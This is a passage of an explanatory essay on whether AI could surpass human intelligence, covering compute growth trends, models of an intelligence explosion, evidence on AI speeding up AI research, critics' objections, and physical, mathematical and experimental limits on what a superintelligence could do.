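David Deutsch raises a more philosophical objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can in principle understand anything that anyone could understand, much as a universal computer can run any program. If he is right, an AI could be faster than people and have more memory, but it could not have a superior kind of understanding. Speed and memory alone would still leave AI plenty of room to exceed the human level. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, a person doing one operation per second by hand would need about 32 million years to work through one second's worth.

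### The advantages of running on a computer

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which increase with computing power:

- **Input and output speed.** A language model can read several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** More hardware can make each step faster or run more lines of thought in parallel.
- **Memory.** An AI can hold far more in working memory than a person and memorise large parts of the internet.
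- **Independence from particular hardware.** An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** Engineers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, then pause, restore or delete the copies as needed.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can exchange records of what they have done, and similar copies can even pool the adjustments that training makes to their internal values.

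The last advantage comes closest to merging minds. If a thousand surgeons each learn something, they can only tell one another about it, but a thousand identical AIs could all have the new skill the next day. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of somebody else's actions may not be enough to learn what causes what. For example, an AI that sees a doctor give a drug only to the sickest patients might conclude that the drug makes people ill.

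Fast communication might also have a drawback. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might never need to form them. Models trained on human text seem able to reason with human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this solves the problem.

### Ten times more effective compute a year

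Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three trends.

| Trend | Growth per year | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | Six decades of Moore's law and related hardware improvements, compiled by Max Roser and colleagues |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times | The past decade of investment, with Epoch AI's data on the total stock of computing power |
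| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | Hernandez and Brown (2020) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) on image recognition, and Ho and colleagues (2024) on language |

Multiplying the three trends gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten. The first two give growth of 3.75 times a year. This roughly agrees with Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3 times a year, which is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). The figure of three for algorithms is less certain. Ho and colleagues put it at about six in 2025, which would bring the total to more than twenty.

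Tenfold growth for ten years would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, but spending can't keep growing fast enough to sustain that. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year and multiplied that amount by 2.5 each year, annual spending would equal the output of the world economy in about six years. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what would happen if investment stopped rising. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task to a quarter every year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

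That would make today's abilities extremely cheap without making any AI cleverer. Greater ability usually requires larger models or longer training, with diminishing returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that ten times the computation reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11%. At that rate, 10 billion times the computation would leave about a third of the error. Small reductions in error have come with large gains in ability so far, but nobody has a formula for converting one into the other. Developers may also run out of high-quality human text later this decade and would then have to rely more on AI-generated data.

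### The intelligence explosion

Projections from the growth trends assume that people remain in charge of research, but I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on.

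How explosive this would be depends on the type of growth. Write *x* for the level of AI ability, *t* for time and *a* for a constant. In exponential growth, d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, which means that ability grows in proportion to its current level and always takes the same time to double. If better AI also made every further percentage gain quicker to achieve, growth might follow d*x*/d*t* = *ax*² instead. Starting from *x*₀, the solution is:

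*x* = *x*₀ / (1 − *ax*₀*t*)

The denominator of this fraction reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*ax*₀), and *x* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and "singularity" originally meant the moment when *x* becomes infinite. With *x*₀ = 1 and *a* = 0.1 per year, that happens after ten years. Ability first doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the ten years.

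The table compares both with slower growth, in which the rate is proportional to the square root of *x*.

| Years | Slower than exponential | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

Nothing physical can become infinite, so hyperbolic growth must end at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing long before the singularity, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown would start. Growth that levelled off at 100 times the starting value would still be a dramatic change. For the first two years, the three kinds of growth are almost impossible to tell apart.

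### Research gets harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses findings like this to argue against an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, smarter machines might only maintain the old pace of progress.

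*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how these forces combine in a standard economic model of research. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the amount of hardware multiplied by *A*, the efficiency with which AI uses it. With a fixed amount of hardware, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to:

*A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is greater, growth is slower than exponential.

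The chip figures favour an explosion in this model. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, and for both rates to hold steady, β has to be about a fifth of λ. Improvements were getting harder to find, but much too slowly to prevent hyperbolic growth if AI had been doing the research and every gain had provided more AI researchers. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β is about three times λ, which would rule out an explosion. Research gets harder in both cases, so predicting whether an explosion would happen requires measuring how much harder AI research in particular is getting.

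In this model, the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run grows explosively, even if none of the researchers becomes more intelligent. The paper therefore suggests calling this an "efficiency explosion". It treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

Thorstad's other objection is that a process can't go faster than its slowest essential part. Suppose AI could do 90% of the work of a research project instantly, but the other 10% still took people as long as before. The project would be only ten times as fast, however brilliant the AI was. In AI research, the slow part could be experiments, because testing an idea for a large model means training one, which takes a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers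 can make up for scarce computing power. The answer was yes in one version of the analysis, but no in another that accounted for the growing size of cutting-edge experiments.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Google's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon's score was above the long-term trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

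A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same interview, gives writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results as examples of such help. Kavukcuoglu also said that human oversight would not disappear completely.

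The two statements can both be true. AI might be doing a large share of the work while harder problems use up the time it saves, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Genewein and colleagues describe progress as a race between these effects, in which a small difference in growth rates eventually decides the outcome. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is better evidence about the pace of research because it came from an assessment of that question. However, it describes one company at one time, and a feedback loop that had only just begun might look the same.

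Many people in the industry expect it to close. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and ask the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace. Company leaders know their own laboratories well, but they also benefit if people believe a breakthrough is near. Still, a request for help in slowing down seems unlikely to be meant as advertising.

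*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether progress would accelerate or level off. Better data may not settle the disagreement, because the experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same new evidence differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing data are mainly benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over. It proposes tracking the extent of automation and its effects directly.

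### Intelligence needs surroundings

François Chollet's essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) rejects the idea that a brain could make itself more intelligent in isolation. A human brain develops its abilities in a human body, among other people and within a culture. Someone with the same kind of brain as Einstein could not discover relativity if they grew up without language or education. Chollet also thinks most human intelligence is stored outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions. Science is already a self-improving system of this kind, and he observes that it has needed exponentially growing resources to make roughly steady progress.

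This argument is good against one genius machine in a sealed room, but weaker against the AI systems that companies are building, which are trained on much of human culture and can use software, search the internet and work in large groups. If civilisation is what makes people intelligent, a million AIs that share what they learn might develop something similar. They would still have to wait for physical processes, such as a drug trial that follows patients for ten years.

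Chollet has since become more optimistic about AGI. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build it, and cut his estimate of how long it would take from about ten years to about five, because newer models could adapt to unfamiliar problems. His new estimate is about reaching the human level and doesn't commit him to expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

### More than one scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't be ranked on a single ladder that rises from mice through people to superintelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do. Kelly expects many specialised kinds of artificial mind, because engineering trade-offs prevent any one design from being best at everything.

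Results from 2026 partly support Kelly. GPT-6 Astra beat the typical person at unfamiliar games but fell well short of professionals on freelance projects. Whether such a system is above or below the human level depends on how much weight each ability gets.

Systems can sometimes be compared without a single scale. A system that is better than another at every task is more capable, however the tasks are weighted. If it is far ahead on nearly all tasks and behind on a few, only a very strange weighting would reverse the order. This is why definitions of superintelligence usually require an advantage across "virtually all" fields. Abilities also tend to improve together. Genewein and colleagues recommend "benchmark stitching", which places the results of many different tests on a common scale. Such a scale would be of little use if a model's score on one test didn't help predict its scores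 on the others.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is strongest when resources are scarce. A squirrel's brain has little room for abilities besides finding nuts, but an AI company can add more memory or have a general model call a specialised one.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do in principle from how much it can change the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

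Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is much room above the human level in many tasks. Nobody can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because perfect play guarantees at least a draw. They think predicting world events may be similar, since much of what decides an election is unknowable in advance. They also think AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. They expected cases like chess, where AI far surpasses people, to be relatively rare among real-world tasks.

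Mathematics has turned out to be one of those cases, and a big one. OpenAI's October results therefore count against the idea that AI has little room to surpass people, but they don't show how much room it has in fields without checkable answers, such as politics or management.

The argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to AI companies themselves. According to CSET, they often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can adopt it the same day, and the feedback that matters for an intelligence explosion takes place inside these companies. AI abilities could then rise quickly while most of the economy changed slowly.

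Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in November 2025, when they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has AI rapidly becoming superintelligent. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They still disagree, mainly about whether that will happen soon.

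### "All humans combined"

Elon Musk has made the best-known forecast of how far AI will go. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. That December he put the probability at about 100% by 2030. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that it would take roughly five years, or until around 2031, two years later than his first forecast.

The wording of Musk's claim matters as much as the date. Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, doesn't mention a total, so the headline could refer to a single person's intelligence. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) has the stronger claim that AI will surpass total human intelligence, with the total including knowledge, behaviour, culture and anything else that belongs to human intelligence. There is no standard way to add these up. IQ scores certainly can't be added, since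 a hundred people with an IQ of 100 are not equivalent to one person with an IQ of 10,000.

AI and human brains are at least easy to compare by raw computation. The world's AI chips could perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second in January 2026. If that capacity doubles every seven months, the date when it exceeds the combined capacity of eight billion human brains depends on the estimate for one brain.

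| Operations per second for one brain | When AI chips match eight billion brains |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | November 2026 |
| 10^15 | Autumn 2030 |
| 10^17 | 2034 |
| 10^21 | 2042 |

With the middle estimate of 10^15, Musk's date of 2030 is almost exactly right if companies can keep buying chips at this rate. Evidence for this reading would come from chip sales and a better estimate of the brain's requirements. But the comparison doesn't depend on what the chips are used for, and extra hardware doesn't supply the software that would make a chip as useful as a brain.

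Measured by **output**, AI would have to accomplish more than everyone on Earth combined. Workers earn somewhat more than half of the world's income, or roughly $60 trillion a year, and much valuable work, such as bringing up children, is unpaid. AI companies' revenue would be a poor measure of their systems' contribution, because the price of a task can fall by three quarters in a year while the task remains just as useful. A better test would compare how much would stop if all AI systems shut down with how much would stop if all people stopped working. In 2026 far more would stop without people, including the AI systems, which need people to run the power stations. A forecast that this will reverse by 2030 would need evidence that AI was taking over whole jobs throughout the economy, at a rate far beyond anything in the history of electricity or computers.

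The natural way to score all humans together on a test is to give them credit for every question that at least one person can answer. They would then get full marks on any test whose authors knew the answers, and an AI could at best match them. For example, people have solved every game in ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's 99.9% can't show that it is better than everyone combined.

Only problems that nobody has solved can show whether AI exceeds the human level. OpenAI's results on 372 open problems make this more plausible in mathematics than in any other field. Even there, the model made progress on only a small share of the problems it tried, and most of them had received attention only from a small group of specialists. Other fields would need similar evidence, such as a series of drugs that clinical trials confirm are effective against diseases no laboratory had been able to treat.

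Musk said AI would do almost everything better than people, except being human, according to RYT9's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). For that to be true, AI would have to outperform people in nearly every field, including ordinary paid work, where even the best model on the Remote Labor Index still falls short of a single human professional on most projects.

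## What would stay out of reach of a superintelligence?

No intelligence could forecast one city's weather for a particular day a year ahead, because it would have to measure the air more precisely than the random motion of molecules allows. Few other tasks are so clearly impossible. Physics, mathematics and the speed of experiments limit every mind, but it takes some work to find out whether they make a particular task impossible.

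Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals, and the energy use, speed and memory of computers (the limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein) |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how quickly |
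| Ignorance | Prediction and control that depend on missing or imprecise measurements |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many operations |
| Logic | Questions that no program can settle, such as the halting problem |

They add that these limits rarely make it possible to predict whether an ASI could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. For instance, knowing the maximum speed of a computer does not help predict whether an ASI could cure ageing unless somebody also knows how much computation the cure would take.

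### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's starting temperature is wrong by a thousandth of a degree, and the error doubles every two days. After 20 days it has doubled ten times and is about one degree, since 2^10 = 1,024. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, the forecaster would need starting data about 1,000 times more precise.

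If errors double every *T* days, the starting error is *e* and the largest acceptable error is *E*, the forecast is useful for:

*T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days

With *T* = 2, making the data ten times finer always adds about 6.6 days to the forecast. A superintelligence could design better instruments and better forecasting programs, but it couldn't change how fast the atmosphere magnifies errors.

In the real atmosphere, better measurements extend forecasts by less than this formula predicts, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error about a gust of wind can spoil the forecast of a thundercloud within an hour, while an error about a whole storm system may take days to matter. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total would never reach eight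 days. This finite limit on forecasts is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

The traditional limit on weather prediction is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 modeling study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors doubled every five days, though people often attribute it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The paper also collects later estimates, which are somewhat longer.

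| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Cutting the starting errors of today's forecasts to a tenth | About 15 days outside the tropics |
| Comparing nearly identical runs of detailed simulations | 17 days outside the tropics, over 20 days in them |
| Averaging many forecasts | About 23 days |

Vonich and Hakim then got much further with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting data had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly. They repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set that they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and enough to be useful in practice for 27.5.

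The method requires the outcome in advance, so these were not real forecasts. They show that GraphCast can get the next month roughly right from some starting conditions, but nobody knows how to find those conditions in time. The adjusted data helped a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error by at most 21%, so much of GraphCast's gain probably came from compensating for its own flaws.

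GraphCast's grid squares in this experiment were about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, far too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, and that slowly changing, large-scale patterns can be predictable for longer. If so, the 33 days would be compatible with the two-week limit.

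But AI models may also be a poor way to measure how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that typical AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. In conventional simulations, the tiniest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the AI models they grow no faster than larger ones. An AI model could even "predict" the past with some skill for 6.5 days, whereas conventional equations break down when run backwards because friction and mixing destroy information.

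Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this behaviour to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour and 1-hour time steps. Small errors in the 1-hour version grew more like those in conventional simulations, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The AI models seem to learn the average effect of small disturbances on the weather without reproducing their rapid growth.

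It is also easy to declare something impossible too early. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data would take about 10^30 years of records. AI needed only about 40 years of records to rival the best physics-based models. The old estimate applied only to one method, in which forecasters search the records for a day that closely matches today.

### Limits that mathematicians have proved

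Complexity theorists study how the number of operations needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. They have proved that for chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, any program that can find the winner from every position needs a number of operations that grows exponentially, which is eventually faster than any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^10.

The proof has two parts. First, an argument similar to Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that some problems take exponential time whatever the method. Second, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 how to turn any problem solvable in exponential time into a position on a large chessboard. A fast method for chess would therefore solve all of these problems quickly, which the first part shows is impossible.

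This proof would limit even a superintelligence, but it rules out very little that anyone wants to do. It concerns perfect play on boards of every size, while ordinary chess is played on a board of one fixed size. Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly. The proof also relies on games that can last exponentially many moves, so it doesn't apply if the rules end long games early.

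AI has started to prove such limits itself. For a table of four numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products, and the two sums differ only in their plus and minus signs. Mathematicians have long known a fast way to calculate the determinant. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that the permanent has no comparably fast method that uses only addition and multiplication.

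The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't settle the more famous question of P versus NP, because real computers can do more than add and multiply.

### Limits that people only believed

Suppose the task is to find 30 people who all know one another in a town of 1,000. Checking a proposed group means looking at 435 pairs, but there are about 2 × 10^57 possible groups, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every such town. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

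Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. A fast method for any one of thousands of NP problems, including this one, would give a fast method for all of them.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim about one of these problems, 3-SAT. An example of 3-SAT is choosing party guests under conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol", where each condition mentions three people. With *n* people to choose from, there are 2^*n* possible guest lists. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) operations, for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

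Researchers widely believed this until October 26, 2026, when OpenAI released a proof that it is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately. One of the company's models had found the paper's main algorithm ten days earlier without human input.

The exponent in OpenAI's method, leaving out a constant, is *n* multiplied by log log *n* / √(log *n*), with logarithms to base 2. This fraction is 0.75 when *n* is 2^64 and about 0.31 when *n* is 2^1024. It eventually falls below any fixed *c*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but very slowly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions on the guest list). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the method to help.

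Other assumptions failed at about the same time. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and researchers thought the work had to grow essentially as *n*². An Anthropic algorithm reduced the exponent to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this would save less than 2% of the work, even if the new method had no extra overhead. A similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points on a map proved false.

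In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch reported that three of his favourite assumptions were false and a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, was true. He also published a draft from two years earlier that gave the reasons for believing the three. Many people had looked for faster methods without success, and Gasarch thought there weren't any. The case for P ≠ NP was stronger, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

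Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers were unlikely to disprove complexity assumptions soon, though nobody could be completely confident in them. His prediction held for ten years. But the long human failure to disprove these assumptions is weak evidence about what a much better mathematician could find, though arguments about superintelligence often treat it as strong.

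In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow points out that the conclusions people had based on the hypothesis may still be true, although the refutation removed their support. For example, the new algorithm gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities.

Theoretical difficulty is also a poor guide to practical difficulty. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), P could equal NP because of an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing programs worked well on the problems people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow struggles to think of real problems, apart from breaking codes, that still need P = NP.

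Designing the best delivery network is one of the hardest problems in NP, but that alone doesn't put it out of a superintelligence's reach. Even if P ≠ NP, a company's particular network might be easy, or a route 1% longer than the best might be good enough. But if P ≠ NP, the Unique Games proof limits how good a fast approximation can be for many problems, at least in the worst case.

Fortnow doesn't expect to see anyone, human or machine, settle P versus NP. A reader of his blog replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that other problems once looked just as hopeless. That is a good reason to doubt predictions about when a proof will come, but not to expect that P = NP.

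### How much can a mind learn from three frames?

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about how much a vast intelligence could learn from very little data. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture, one bit per second. The people of Earth, who have an average IQ of 140, spend ten years analysing it before the next picture arrives. After a few pictures they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five spatial dimensions. Humanity represents a superintelligence, and the slow, rather dim aliens its makers.

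Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, as a serious hypothesis though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He reasons that each bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 20 bits could in theory pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones. A picture contains millions of bits, and people use only a tiny part of its information.

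The same data can fit many theories. A webcam that takes 30 frames a second would show an apple falling about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 by the third. Constant acceleration can fit any three heights exactly, so three frames can't show whether the acceleration is constant. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by about a billionth of a metre at most, and a slightly different value for the strength of gravity would hide that difference. Practically none of the information in the video helps to choose between the two theories, however many bits it contains.

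The story illustrates this. After the first picture, two incompatible theories survive ten years of study by the best minds on Earth. The first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of data, then rule out one of them.

Yudkowsky's claim is more modest than many people's version of it, because thinking of a theory is different from knowing it is true. A superintelligence might well think of general relativity very early, but to test it, it would still need an observation for which rival theories predict different results, such as the slow shift in Mercury's orbit. A better thinker could choose that observation more cleverly and avoid many useless experiments.

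### Experiments that nobody can hurry

An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person can't make patients age 1,000 times faster. It could test 1,000 drugs at once, and a bigger trial would give more precise results after a year. But a one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that takes ten years to appear, however many patients it includes.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers can crash simulated cars because they know the relevant equations and can measure the materials. Genewein and colleagues think simulations may not be precise enough for the weather, living organisms, economies and societies, in which case experiments on them would have to run in real time. Checking whether a simulated body responds correctly to a drug over ten years also requires ten years of data from real bodies. Old medical records can provide some of this data, but not for a drug that nobody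 has taken.

### A procedure for testing claims

These limits suggest four steps for judging a claim that a superintelligence could, or couldn't, do something:

1. State the task and how accurate the result has to be.
2. Look for a proved bound on that task, not just on one method of doing it.
3. Ask whether an approximation would be good enough.
4. Work out what data and how much time it would need.

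### One city's weather a year ahead

A superintelligence almost certainly couldn't reliably predict the temperature in Paris at noon on this date next year to within 2 °C. This hasn't been proved mathematically for the real atmosphere, but the arithmetic of chaos is almost as convincing. If errors double every two days, they double about 182 times in a year and grow by a factor of more than 10^54. Even if they double every five days, Charney's slower rate, they grow by a factor of about 10^22, so the starting temperatures would have to be correct to about 2 × 10^-22 °C. The random motion of molecules makes the temperature of a cubic metre of air vary by more than 10^-11 °C, so the air doesn't have a temperature that precise.

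An approximate forecast is easy if the user will accept odds. Past records show how often it rains in Paris at this time of year, and slow changes in the oceans can shift those odds. A superintelligence could probably estimate them better than today's forecasters. More data would improve its estimates, but they would never become a reliable forecast for a single day.

### Simulating a whole cell

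A bacterium contains roughly 10^11 atoms, and a program that follows them needs about 10^15 time steps per simulated second. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, simulating one second of the bacterium's life takes 10^29 operations. LineShine would need about 1,400 years to do this, and nearly 2 million years to simulate the 20 minutes the bacterium can take to divide.

This is a limit of current machines, since no known law of physics rules out a computer a few million times as fast. Exact quantum simulation would be far harder, and chaos would prevent anyone from predicting each atom's path. But biologists rarely need either. They want to know things like how fast the cell grows and which genes it can't live without.

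Much simpler models can already answer some of those questions. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues at Stanford published a model of a bacterium with 525 genes. The model treated the cell as interacting processes instead of individual atoms, and predicted with 79% accuracy whether the cell could survive without a particular gene. To do much better, modellers need measurements of the rates of many reactions inside living cells. A superintelligence could choose the most informative measurements and build better models from them, so useful whole-cell simulation looks well within its reach.

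### Curing ageing

"Curing ageing" also needs a definition. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a cure could be a treatment that stops this rise. No known theorem or law of physics rules that out. The second law of thermodynamics allows it because a body can take in energy and use it for repairs. In the laboratory, the death rate of hydras, which are tiny freshwater animals, doesn't increase with age, though a human brain may be much harder to repair than a hydra.

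An approximation would be very valuable, since a drug that only slowed ageing would give people many more healthy years. A trial could also detect the effect fairly soon. Suppose that 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and that a trial gives a treatment to 10,000 people of that age and a placebo to another 10,000. If the treatment stops the risk of death from rising with age, then after four years the treated group will have about 200 deaths a year for every 10,000 survivors, compared with about 280 in the placebo group. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

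Four years would not be enough to show that the treatment keeps working for 50 years, or that it doesn't cause cancer after 20. Even if a superintelligence invented the treatment in an afternoon, people would have to wait decades to be sure that it worked. If it failed, the next treatment would need its own trial. A superintelligence could shorten the search by testing many treatments in parallel, using short-lived animals and finding early signs of success in the blood, but researchers would have to confirm that those signs predict longer life.
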